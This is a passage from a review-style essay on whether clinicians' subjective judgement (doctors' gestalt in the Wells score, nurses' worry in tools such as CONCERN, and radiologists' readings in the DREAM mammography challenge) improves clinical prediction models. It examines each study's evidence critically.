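Doctors may notice things that the other items in the score leave out. *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* is based on interviews with 28 family doctors about how they had come to suspect an embolism. They became suspicious when nothing pointed to another illness, when the patient's state had changed suddenly, or when they sensed that the trouble was serious. No Wells item covers a sudden change. Having missed an embolism in the past also made the doctors warier, though this may reflect their own experience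 more than the patient's condition.

### Gestalt against the scores

A doctor's full estimate can predict an embolism better than the whole Wells score. In an analysis of 1,038 emergency patients, 31% of whom had an embolism, the c-statistic was 0.81 for the doctors' gestalt, 0.71 for Wells and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. Doctors put 24% of the patients in the high-risk group, and 72% of these had an embolism. Wells put 7% there, and 58% of them had one. The review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* also cites this analysis.

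This goes against the usual result, but the doctors had examined the patients and could use anything they noticed, while the scores used only seven or eight items. The Wells score records the doctor's opinion only as yes or no, so a doctor who is almost certain adds the same 3 points as one who is just over 50% sure.

The advantage disappeared in primary care. *Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism in Primary Care* (2016) had family doctors estimate the probability of an embolism from 0% to 100% and also work out the Wells score for the same 598 patients. The c-statistic was 0.77 for their estimates and 0.80 for the score, a difference well within the margin of error. Combined with a D-dimer test, the score ruled out an embolism in 45% of patients and the doctors' estimates in only 25%, with similar rates of missed cases (1.5% and 1.3%). Some of that gap comes from the researchers' cut-off, which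 counted patients as low-risk only if the doctor estimated the probability at under 20%. But the gap also fits a broader pattern described by van Maanen and colleagues, in which doctors who rely on their overall impression alone overestimate the risk and order more scans.

Wells did better than Geneva among the emergency patients. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* reports the same ranking and suggests the doctor's opinion as a possible reason. But the two scores also weigh pulse, age and leg signs differently, so comparing them can't show how much the opinion contributes.

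### A better model without the opinion

Van Es, Takada and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*, left the doctor's opinion out of their model so that less experienced doctors could use it in any setting. They pooled data on 28,305 patients from 16 studies and used age, sex, earlier clots, recent surgery or immobility, coughing up blood, cancer, signs of a leg clot, being in hospital already, and the D-dimer level as predictors. The model reached a c-statistic of 0.87, and they accept that subjective items might have made it more accurate.

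For comparison, they fitted models to the D-dimer result and the seven Wells items, which include the doctor's opinion. These models reached 0.73 when the D-dimer result was recorded only as above or below an age-adjusted limit, and 0.79 when it was split into three bands (under 500, 500 to 999, and 1,000 or more).

The new model's lead doesn't show that the opinion is dispensable, because the model also used the exact D-dimer level. The median level was 2,780 in patients with an embolism and 522 in those without, but a single limit treats 600 and 6,000 as the same result. The two Wells models share all seven items and differ only in how they code the blood test, and moving to three bands raised the c-statistic by 0.06. The new model's remaining lead of 0.08 could come entirely from finer use of D-dimer and from the added facts, such as age and sex. Leaving out the opinion may even have reduced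 its accuracy.

Fitting the new model to the same patients with and without the doctor's opinion would isolate the opinion's effect. The data largely exist, since 14 of the 16 studies recorded it. Until someone makes that comparison, the result supports the narrower conclusion that a hospital that codes its blood test crudely would gain more from fixing that than from the doctor's 3 points.

Van Es and colleagues argue that subjective items transfer poorly between settings. Their objective model also had this problem. It predicted almost exactly the right number of embolisms across all the studies combined, but in individual studies the actual number ranged from 0.58 to 1.69 times the prediction.

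Ortiz, Saeed and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer in the Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism*, tried to make this item objective. They reviewed the records of 894 patients at a Californian university hospital and replaced the doctor's opinion with fixed criteria for four competing diagnoses: pneumonia, a flare-up of chronic lung disease, a heart attack or threatened heart attack, and heart failure. The substitute had a c-statistic of 0.63, against 0.70 for the doctor's opinion in earlier research, and they conclude that it lacked the clinical judgement in the original. The comparison is suggestive, but it is between different groups of patients. Everyone in their sample had already had a scan, so doctors' suspicions had partly determined who was included.

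### Disagreement between doctors

Two doctors can answer this item differently for the same patient, and that changes the score by 3 points, which is a lot. A July 2026 review by Saito, Tateishi and colleagues, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, calls the item a notable limitation of the Wells score for this reason, and adds that the score's wide adoption may reflect how hard embolisms are to diagnose.

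In the studies that van Maanen and colleagues pooled, doctors differed in how readily they said yes, even when their patients had a similar risk. In a Swiss study led by Perrier, 23.7% of patients had an embolism and doctors said yes for 29.4%. In a Dutch study led by van Belle, 21.2% had an embolism and doctors said yes for 61.5%. Across the 16 studies, a yes multiplied the risk by anything from 1.46 to 7.71, so a fixed 3 points will be too many in some hospitals and too few in others.

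Experience probably explains some of this, since *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* describes a trend towards greater accuracy in more experienced doctors. Some doctors may also answer with the scan in mind, because the score helps decide who gets one. A doctor who wants a scan for the woman with the gallbladder operation cannot honestly change her pulse or the date of her surgery, but can decide that an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. The accuracy figures don't show whether a doctor did this or was sincerely worried.

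### Answers given after the blood test

The item is meant to record what the doctor thinks before the D-dimer result arrives. In practice, a nurse may take blood when the patient arrives, and the result may be ready before the doctor sees the patient. Gibson, Douma and colleagues (2010), in *Application of a decision rule and a D-dimer assay*, found that doctors who knew of an abnormal result before seeing the patient gave higher scores. They recommend examining the patient before looking at the result.

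If the doctor sees the D-dimer result before giving an opinion, the test counts twice, once through that opinion and once on its own. Under Wells, a doctor who adds 3 points after seeing a raised result changes little, because the raised result leads to a scan anyway. The risk comes from a normal result, which may lead a doctor who would have said yes to say no. This can lower a patient's score from 4.5 to 1.5, and the doctor may then use the same result to rule out an embolism, although a normal D-dimer cannot safely rule one out in a high-risk patient. Under YEARS, a result of 700 might persuade a doctor to say yes, which lowers the limit from 1,000 to 500 and leads to a scan that the rule would otherwise have avoided.

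Accounts differ on whether this affected the pooled studies. Van Maanen and colleagues state that doctors in all of them were told to answer before they knew the D-dimer result. Mathews writes that in some studies they answered afterwards. Both may be true if busy doctors did not always follow the instructions. If so, some of the threefold difference is due to the blood test.

### When the record has no opinion in it

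Doctors often find scores tedious to fill in. At Zhang and colleagues' hospital group, doctors who used a Wells tool found embolisms in a larger share of their scans, but doctors dismissed the tool in 65% of cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that calculates the score from the electronic record. It reads the pulse directly and searches the triage nurse's notes for 192 phrases that describe a swollen or painful leg. The record has no field for the doctor's opinion, so they gave the 3 points for it to all 202 patients in the study, reasoning that a doctor who had ordered a scan must have been worried.

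Giving every patient the 3 points for the doctor's opinion cannot help to rank them. It only lowers the threshold, so that anyone with more than 1 point from the other six items counts as likely to have an embolism. The program agreed with two clinicians' reading of the charts on 92% of patients, but the clinicians had also given everyone the 3 points, so the agreement is no evidence about the opinion item. If the program is to advise doctors on whether to order a scan, it also can't infer their worry from the order, because they haven't placed one yet. If it kept the 3 points for everyone, any patient with a suspected embolism and a pulse above 100 would go straight for a scan. Zhang and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the program fills in the items it can retrieve accurately and the doctor enters the rest.

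Eksioglu, Azapoglu Kaymak and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus*, took nearly the opposite approach with 1,423 emergency patients in Istanbul, all of whom had been scanned. They scored the doctor's opinion as 0 unless the doctor had written it down or had ordered a scan that the YEARS rule did not call for. The second condition is a form of passive capture. The opinion is worth 3 points, and the median Wells total among patients who had an embolism was 1.5, so at least half of them got no points for it. In New York, every patient who had a scan got the 3 points.

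In an Istanbul study, the Wells score combined with a D-dimer limit of 500 had a c-statistic of 0.507, barely better than guessing. Eksioglu and colleagues partly blame the score's subjective item, but the Geneva score, which has no such item, did just as badly at 0.506. A more likely cause is that the study included only patients whom a doctor had already chosen to scan, 70% of whom had COVID-19.

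### The history item in the HEART score

Doctors use the HEART score to decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. It gives 0 to 2 points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 3 or less counts as low risk. For history, the doctor grades how much the patient's account sounds like a heart problem. A 55-year-old smoker with a normal electrocardiogram and normal troponin has 2 points before the doctor grades his account. If it sounds moderately suspicious, he has 3 and can probably go home, but if it sounds highly suspicious, he has 4 and stays for more tests.

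Saito and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 25,266 patients, in which 99% of those with a low score had no major cardiac event in the short term. They also describe a randomised trial of the HEART Pathway, which combines the score with troponin tests at arrival and three hours later. The pathway raised early discharges from 18.4% to 39.7% and cut the median stay from 21.9 hours to 9.9. Because the trial tested the score and the troponin tests together, the repeated tests may account for much of the improvement.

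Doctors' overall impressions seem less reliable for heart attacks than for embolisms. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 840 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, in which doctors' impressions had a c-statistic of 0.64 for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one). Only 23 patients had the condition, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. The researchers also excluded patients whose electrocardiogram showed signs of a heart attack, which left the doctors with the harder cases.

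## Nurses' worry as a warning signal in hospitals

Doctors who fill in the Wells score give one opinion about one disease, while ward nurses watch the same patients for a whole shift and may notice any kind of decline. In many hospitals, worry alone is enough reason for a nurse to call the rapid response team, which treats ward patients who suddenly get worse. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports that worry is the most common reason for these calls. Such a call overrides the patient's warning score without changing it.

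Researchers have tried two ways of turning nurses' worry into a model input. One is to have nurses rate it on a scale. The other is to infer it from how often nurses check a patient and what they write in the record.

### Asking nurses to rate their worry

Nurses' worry is vague and therefore hard to rate. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed what triggers it in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients on general wards*, hoping to put nurses' intuition into words. Many hospitals use worry as a reason to call for help, but Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) found in *When Nurses Worry* that its meaning was still not always clear.

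The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) breaks worry into nine signs that a nurse can mark separately. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) lists them as breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's report of feeling unwell, and the nurse's subjective impression. Several overlap with vital signs but include details that the measurements leave out. For example, a breathing rate of 18 per minute adds no points under NEWS2, but the nurse may see that the patient is struggling with each breath.

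Nurses on three surgical wards of a 500-bed teaching hospital scored their patients once a shift and whenever they felt worried. Each of the nine DENWIS signs was associated with unexpected death or an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. In this hospital, adding the signs to a score based on vital signs improved the prediction of these events. The study excluded patients who were mentally incapacitated or not native speakers. Nurses' observations may matter most for these patients, since they are the least able to say that something is wrong.

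About 150 staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota helped to design the Worry Factor, a single question that nurses answer on a scale from 0 to 4. Nurses give 0 or 1 to patients they think are not deteriorating, and 2, 3 or 4 as they become more worried or more certain. On four wards with 100 beds, they filled in a form at the start of each shift and updated it when their view changed. Romero-Brufau and colleagues collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift).

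On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% risk of moving to intensive care. The risk was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4. The c-statistic for a move within 24 hours was 0.96 with all five levels and 0.92 with the levels merged into three. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that this is higher than for most published warning scores.

There are reasons to discount the figure. It rests on only 76 moves to intensive care. Nurses could raise the score at any moment, including when the patient was already collapsing, and a rise shortly before the transfer counted as a correct prediction. Nurses also acted on their worry, calling a doctor or another senior clinician in 93% of cases when the score rose to 2 and in 98% when it rose to 4. Some of those calls will have led to the transfer that the score was credited with predicting, and others to treatment that made a transfer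 unnecessary. The study also didn't calculate a vital-sign score for the same patients, so it doesn't show how much nurses' worry would add to one.

A panel of reviewers who did not know the scores checked 492 cases in which nurses had suspected a deterioration, and confirmed 380 of them (77%). The panel confirmed 68% of the cases flagged by nurses in their first year and 79% of those flagged by other nurses. Because the panel saw only flagged cases, these figures show how often the worry was justified but give little information about how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

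The study also compared two nurses' views of the same patient on 611 patient-shifts. They agreed on the exact score 70% of the time and on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. The 93% is weaker evidence than it seems, because nurses gave about 98% of patients a 0 or a 1 at the start of a shift, and two nurses scoring at random in those proportions would agree on deterioration about 96% of the time. The agreement would mean more if the 611 patient-shifts included unusually many worrying patients.

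Part of what worries a nurse can be written down as plain observations. In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need to escalate care*, Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,581 patients for whom a Californian hospital had called its rapid response team. A model with eight bedside observations, such as laboured breathing, cold skin, jaundice and the time it takes for colour to return to a pressed fingertip, had a c-statistic of 0.790 for death within 24 hours, against 0.704 for NEWS, the first version of the British score. Of 520 patients with none of four key observations, two died within a day, compared with 116 of the 857 who had at least two.

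These patients were so ill that 93% had a NEWS of 5 or more, so the score could do little to tell them apart. Sebat and colleagues also tested their model on the same patients they fitted it to, and they warn that it may be overfitted. Two of the eight observations, altered mental state and extra oxygen, are already in NEWS. The result is a good reason to test adding cold or mottled skin to a score, which a hospital could do without asking anybody how worried they feel.

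### Inferring worry from the chart

A team led by Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato built CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), a system that detects nurses' worry without giving them another rating form to fill in. It relies on the fact that worried nurses check patients more often and write more.

Suppose a nurse is worried by how a patient looks, on a ward that requires vital signs every six hours. She takes his every two hours, including at three in the morning. She keeps turning up his oxygen to hold his oxygen reading normal, and explains this to the doctor in a comment beside the reading. When his heart rate drifts down to 60 from its usual 90 or so, she holds back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. His readings may all be unalarming, but each of her actions leaves a timestamped entry in the record.

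*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain of Clinical Expertise* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses nurses' chart entries. It counts how often nurses measured each of five vital signs, how often they took all five together or only one, and how often they added a comment to each. It also counts nursing notes, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld. The model splits each of these 15 counts into entries made at usual and unusual times, for a total of 30. A language-processing program searches the notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain, abnormal mental state and "general concern". The model also uses the month, the weekday, the hour and how long the patient has been in hospital. The counts don't include the readings themselves, so a pulse of 70 counts the same as a pulse of 130.

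Every hour, the system uses the past 24 hours of entries to estimate the risk of deterioration over the next 24, then turns the estimate into a colour. The designers set the bands so that 2–3% of patients would be red, 20–25% yellow and the rest green, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). The colour appears as an icon beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and no alarm interrupts them. Double-clicking the icon shows which factors produced the colour and how it has changed over up to 72 hours.

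Outsiders cannot easily check the details because the designers treat the algorithm as intellectual property. The protocol describes a logistic regression, chosen partly because clinicians wanted a model they could understand, but the trial report describes a gradient-boosted decision tree, which is more complex. The 2021 feature list is for version 2.0, but the trial used version 1.5.

The team often states that CONCERN can predict deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. A red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high NEWS was about an event 6 hours later, and the 42 hours is the difference. It isn't the average gap between two alarms for the same patient. It also depends on where each score's top band starts, because a band that holds only the most worrying 2–3% of patients will be more informative than a wider one.

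A more useful result in the same paper comes from analyzing three scores together. Patients with a red CONCERN score had 6.7 times the hazard (the rate of events at any given moment) of patients with a low score, after adjusting for the other two scores. The figure was 1.6 for a high NEWS and 1.7 for a high MEWS, an older vital-sign score. The nurses' charting therefore added predictive information beyond the other two scores, at least when each score is reduced to three bands. But the events included rapid response calls, which nurses often make because they are worried, so to some extent the model was using nurses' worry to predict what nurses would do about it.

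### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN is one of the few warning scores tested in a large randomised trial. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues) appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial covered 74 units in four hospitals belonging to two health systems in the north-eastern United States. A computer assigned 37 units to show the coloured icon and 37 to carry on as usual. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. The analysis included 60,893 hospital stays and left out patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

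| Outcome | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as the first event | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis as the first event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned move to intensive care as the first event | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |

The trial found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or 30-day readmissions. The preprint gives the reduction in length of stay as 11.2%, but its rate ratio of 0.914 and its two averages both correspond to 8.6%.

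The 35.6% reduction in the risk of death is large and statistically strong, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.2% to 46.8%. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reports death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% with usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. These are raw rates, and by chance the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 in the group that showed the score. The 35.6% figure adjusts for whether a patient was in intensive care, and is somewhat smaller than the 42% reduction that the raw rates imply.

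The trial was pragmatic, meaning it tested the system under ordinary hospital conditions, which made the comparison less clean. Patients moved between units that showed the score and units that did not. The analysis assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so a patient could count towards both groups during one stay. Patients often move because they are getting sicker or better, so the moves were not random. The team dropped its plan to compare whole units over time because so many patients moved. Staff also knew whether they were seeing the score, and the pandemic ran through both years.

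Another difficulty is that the analysis counts only each patient's first event, so a patient who had an unplanned move to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer and not as a death. Showing the score led to more transfers, so part of the drop in deaths could come from counting some deaths as transfers. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop. In the raw counts there were about 0.2 more transfers and 0.4 fewer deaths per 100 stays, so even if every extra transferred patient had died, about half of the difference in deaths would remain. Comparing all deaths, whatever came before them, would be a better test.

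Rossetti and colleagues think there were fewer deaths because doctors moved patients to intensive care sooner, when treatment could still change the outcome. This seems the most natural explanation for the combination of more transfers and fewer deaths.

Even so, the trial doesn't show what the nurses' signals contributed. It compared usual care with a package that included a new icon in everyone's patient list, a trend line, training sessions, posters and a model based on charting. An icon based on vital signs alone, in the same place and with the same training, might have saved as many patients. To find out, a hospital system would have to randomise units to usual care, an icon based on vital signs, or an icon based on both vital signs and nurses' signals.

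### What the nurses' signals add

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from comparing predictions on past data. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict cardiac arrest and death 12 hours ahead. One model used clinical data such as vital signs, a second used the kind of nurse documentation patterns that CONCERN relies on, and a third used both.

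They scored the models by F-measure, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alerts that an event follows, and recall is the share of events that an alert precedes. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that flagged every patient on a ward where 1% will die would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.01, for an F-measure of about 0.02. If one alert in five is right and the alerts catch a third of all events, the F-measure is 0.25.

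The clinical data alone reached an F-measure of 0.16, the nurses' signals alone 0.19 and the two together 0.25. Both the signals and the vital signs therefore clearly added predictive value. The gain from 0.16 to 0.25 could mean many fewer false alarms for the same number of deaths caught, but the F-measure doesn't show how much of the gain came from precision and how much from recall. It also depends on how common the event is and where the alert threshold lies, so these figures can't be compared with the c-statistics for NEWS2 or the Worry Factor. Versions of the three models that first grouped patients by the shape of their trends over time all did much worse, at 0.06.

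This result is more convincing than the earlier comparison with NEWS because its outcome, cardiac arrest, is not something staff decide, unlike transfers and rapid response calls. However, Rossetti and Cato are among the paper's authors, so this is not an independent check. The approach also needs wider testing. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration based on nursing documentation patterns*, noted that researchers had validated such models on data from only four hospitals in two health systems, and set out to test them across many American hospitals.

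### Models that repeat what staff already suspect

Critics of hospital prediction models object to inputs of this kind in general, because a model that learns from what clinicians do may only show them what they already think.

Hospital records contain many traces of staff worry. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of the 174 tests they could compare, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did. A blood count ordered at three in the morning suggests that somebody was worried, whatever the result.

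Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data that clinicians' decisions had generated, without test results or vital signs. From the charges on the first day in hospital, the models predicted death during the stay with a c-statistic of 0.89, close to that of published models that had the full medical record. A model with full records and a similar score may therefore get much of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions.

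*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, which had already done badly in an outside evaluation. The model's c-statistic was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, but some of those predictions came after staff had recognised the illness and begun to treat it. When the researchers kept only predictions made before that point, the c-statistic fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

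CONCERN is designed to use only what nurses do or write, so the same objection applies to it. But the objection matters most when an alert goes back to the person whose actions produced it. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture gains nothing from a sepsis warning based on that order. CONCERN takes signals from nurses and shows them to doctors, who rarely read nurses' comments in the chart. A doctor who didn't know that the nurse was worried learns something from the icon, even if the model has found nothing that the nurse didn't know.

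The Mayo figures suggest that the doctor may already know more often than one would think, because nurses there had phoned someone after nearly every rise to 2 or more. CONCERN would then add most when nurses are uneasy but not yet ready to call, or when they called and nobody came. The second case is common. Even after a rise to 4, a clinician at Mayo came to the bedside only 43% of the time. An equivalent of the sepsis test would discard every CONCERN score issued after a nurse first phoned a doctor about the patient, and measure how well the remaining scores predict death.

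### Whether nurses chart differently once charting sets off an alert

According to the supplement to the published trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), the CONCERN team originally planned to release a new version of its model every three months, because nurses' documentation patterns might shift in response to an algorithm that uses them. On the advice of the study's advisory board, the team instead checked the model's performance at the first site before starting at the second. They concluded that it needed no update and used one version throughout the trial.

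That check is the only measurement on the subject in the trial's supplement, which gives no figures for it. It also measured how well the model predicted, which could stay the same for a while even if nurses charted more. A direct measurement would compare how often nurses took and recorded vital signs for patients with similar readings in units that showed the score and units that did not. The trial collected the data for this comparison, and the team has offered to share de-identified data with approved researchers.

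Nurses would have reasons to change how they chart. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggests that the system might encourage nurses to show their worry through charting, which she doesn't consider a flaw. A nurse who wants a doctor to look at a patient could take an extra set of vital signs at an odd hour, and she would probably be worried. As with the uneasy nurse's flags, the model's old weights would then overstate the risk.

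Extra charting is at least harder to overdo than ticking a box, because each set of vital signs takes time at the bedside. But that extra time undercuts one of the reasons for passive capture. Rossetti and colleagues criticised DENWIS and the Worry Factor for adding to nurses' paperwork, and if nurses chart more to turn a patient yellow, passive capture adds to it too.

The opposite error, in which a deteriorating patient's score stays green, may be more dangerous. Gleason notes that charting habits differ between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter vital signs long after taking them. A nurse with too many patients will record fewer signs of worry about each one, so a patient could stay green because the ward is short of staff. A Worry Factor rating of 3 means the same on a quiet night as on a busy one, provided the nurse has time to record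 it. Sensors that monitor the patient directly would not depend on the nurse's workload, but they would not record her judgement either.

A hospital can watch for both errors by tracking patients' colours and outcomes. If the share of red patients climbs above the intended 2–3% while a smaller share of them die or are transferred, nurses are probably charting more for the same degree of worry. If green patients on busy wards die more often than green patients elsewhere, the model is probably underestimating their risk because nurses there have too little time to chart their concerns.

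## Doctors' readings of scans fed to an algorithm

A radiologist's reading of a scan is easier to study than a nurse's worry, because hospitals keep both the image and the reading, and a later biopsy often shows whether the reading was right. But a nurse can observe things about a patient that aren't among the warning score's inputs, while the radiologist and the algorithm may have the same image. If adding the reading still improves the prediction, the radiologist may have noticed something in the image that the algorithm missed, and a better algorithm might later detect it.

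### Recall decisions in the DREAM mammography challenge

American clinics call back about one in ten women after a screening mammogram, and only 4% to 5% of them have cancer. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a competition held in 2016 and 2017 to improve on this. Its 126 teams wrote algorithms to predict whether a woman would be diagnosed with cancer within 12 months.

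The organisers combined the eight best algorithms using a logistic regression that took each one's score, between 0 and 1, as an input. A second version had one more input, which was 1 if the radiologist had recalled the woman and 0 if not. The organisers fitted both versions on data from women screened by Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, and tested them on other women from that system and on 68,008 women screened in the Stockholm region.

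| Method | AUC, Washington | Specificity, Washington | AUC, Stockholm | Specificity, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 0.858 | 66.3% | 0.903 | 88.0% |
| Eight algorithms | 0.895 | 76.1% | 0.923 | 92.5% |
| One radiologist | about 0.88 | 90.5% | about 0.87 | 96.7% |
| Eight algorithms and one radiologist | 0.942 | 92.0% | 0.942 | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom a method does not recall. The table compares methods at the point where each detects the same share of cancers as the radiologists did, 85.9% in Washington and 77.1% in Stockholm. The radiologists' AUCs are the average of their detection rate and their specificity, since a yes-or-no decision gives no finer ranking. AUC is therefore a poor guide here. The eight algorithms have a slightly higher AUC than the Washington radiologists, but at the same detection rate they would recall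 more than twice as many women without cancer.

Combining the radiologist's decision with the algorithms worked much better than the algorithms alone and slightly better than the radiologist alone. In Washington, the combination would spare about 15 of every 1,000 healthy women a recall. Schaffter and colleagues estimate that it would spare more than half a million American women a recall each year.

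Swedish clinics have two radiologists read each mammogram and agree on a decision. These joint decisions caught 83.9% of cancers with a specificity of 98.5%. One radiologist plus eight algorithms caught 77.1% at the same specificity, so a second radiologist helped more than the algorithms did. When the organisers fed the joint decision into their formula, specificity fell to 98.1%. Schaffter and colleagues think the formula gave the joint decision too little weight because it had learned its weights from radiologists working alone. A hospital that improves its readers would therefore have to refit its model to benefit from the improvement.

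The outcome measure also favours the radiologists somewhat. A woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy found it within a year, and biopsies usually follow a recall. If a radiologist missed a slow-growing tumour that an algorithm had flagged, the algorithm's warning may well count as a false alarm in the data.

Because these were past decisions, the challenge cannot show whether radiologists would recall differently if a formula made the final decision. Schaffter and colleagues called the arrangement theoretical in 2020, and the best-known trials since then have instead given the algorithm's output to radiologists. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish study from 2020 that used past mammograms from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. It suggested that software could clear many mammograms without a radiologist and pick out women for extra imaging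 after two radiologists had cleared them. The same group, led by Dembrower, followed it with a prospective study in 2021 and 2022. A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomised nearly 106,000 women and used software to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Its 2025 results showed 29% more cancers detected than with standard double reading, and 44% less reading work. These trials used newer algorithms than those of 2017, but they do not test the DREAM formula, because radiologists still decided whom to recall.

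### Using an opinion only in some groups

The DREAM formula gives a recall the same weight for every woman. Alur and colleagues propose using an expert's opinion only for the kinds of case where it helps. Their method starts from a set of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use, and sorts cases into groups that none of those algorithms can usefully divide further. A group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the set,

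|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*,

where *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small tolerance. In words, within the group no algorithm's prediction has more than a slight relation to what happens.

Suppose one such group contains 100 chest X-rays, and 60 of the patients have a partly collapsed lung. The best an algorithm can do is give every patient a 60% risk, which has an average squared error of 0.24. A radiologist then reads all 100 X-rays.

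| Radiologist's reading | Collapsed lung | No collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| No | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The method next calculates the covariance between the reading and the outcome, which is the share of patients with both a yes and a collapsed lung, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. This gives 0.48 − 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.096. Because the covariance isn't zero, the method fits a regression for this group alone, with the radiologist's reading as the only input. The regression gives a risk of 75% after a yes and 33% after a no, and the squared error falls to 0.20. Alur and colleagues prove that the error must fall by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small allowance for *α*. In this group, the guaranteed fall is about 0.037 and the actual fall is 0.04.

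In another group, the radiologist might report a collapsed lung in half of the patients who have one and half of those who don't. The covariance between the reading and the true condition would then be zero and the regression would give the reading no weight, so the hospital could stop asking for it.

The covariance can also test whether the radiologist adds expertise. If the algorithms answer only yes or no, and one of them already contained everything useful in the radiologist's reading, the covariance within a group could be at most √(*α*/2). When *α* is 0.002, that limit is about 0.032, so a covariance of 0.096 would show that no algorithm in the set can replace the radiologist. With only 100 patients, some of the 0.096 could be due to chance, so a real test also needs a margin of error.

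Alur and colleagues tested this approach on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. They compared the algorithms with three radiologists, using the votes of five others as the reference for whether each X-ray showed a collapsed lung. Across all 500, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But among the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, the three radiologists correctly ruled it out in 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of those without one, and correctly identified it in 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of those with one.

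Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group. But they measure performance with a correlation, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer, as the algorithms did here by predicting a collapsed lung for everyone. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without, so the algorithms were right about 106 of the 148. The radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Letting the second radiologist overrule the algorithms would have added nine mistakes, which would make sense only for a hospital that cared much more about false alarms than missed cases. The same radiologist's reading is still useful as an input, because 78% of the patients marked yes had a collapsed lung, compared with 59% of those marked no.

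These radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so they had no private information in the strict sense but got more out of the same image. The eight algorithms date from around 2020, and a stronger one might split the group of 148 without help. If the eight compute graded scores before giving yes-or-no answers, those scores might split it too. Other radiologists supplied the correct answers, which may favour anyone with the same training. The researchers got similar results for two other lung conditions and had too few patients to be sure about two more.

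The researchers also tested people on photographs of teams who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm using 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages, predicted which teams had succeeded with 72.2% accuracy. The best group of people reached 67.3%, but people's guesses still predicted success within every set of photos that the algorithm could not tell apart. This is probably because the 33 features leave out much of what a photo shows.

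### The same method in the emergency department

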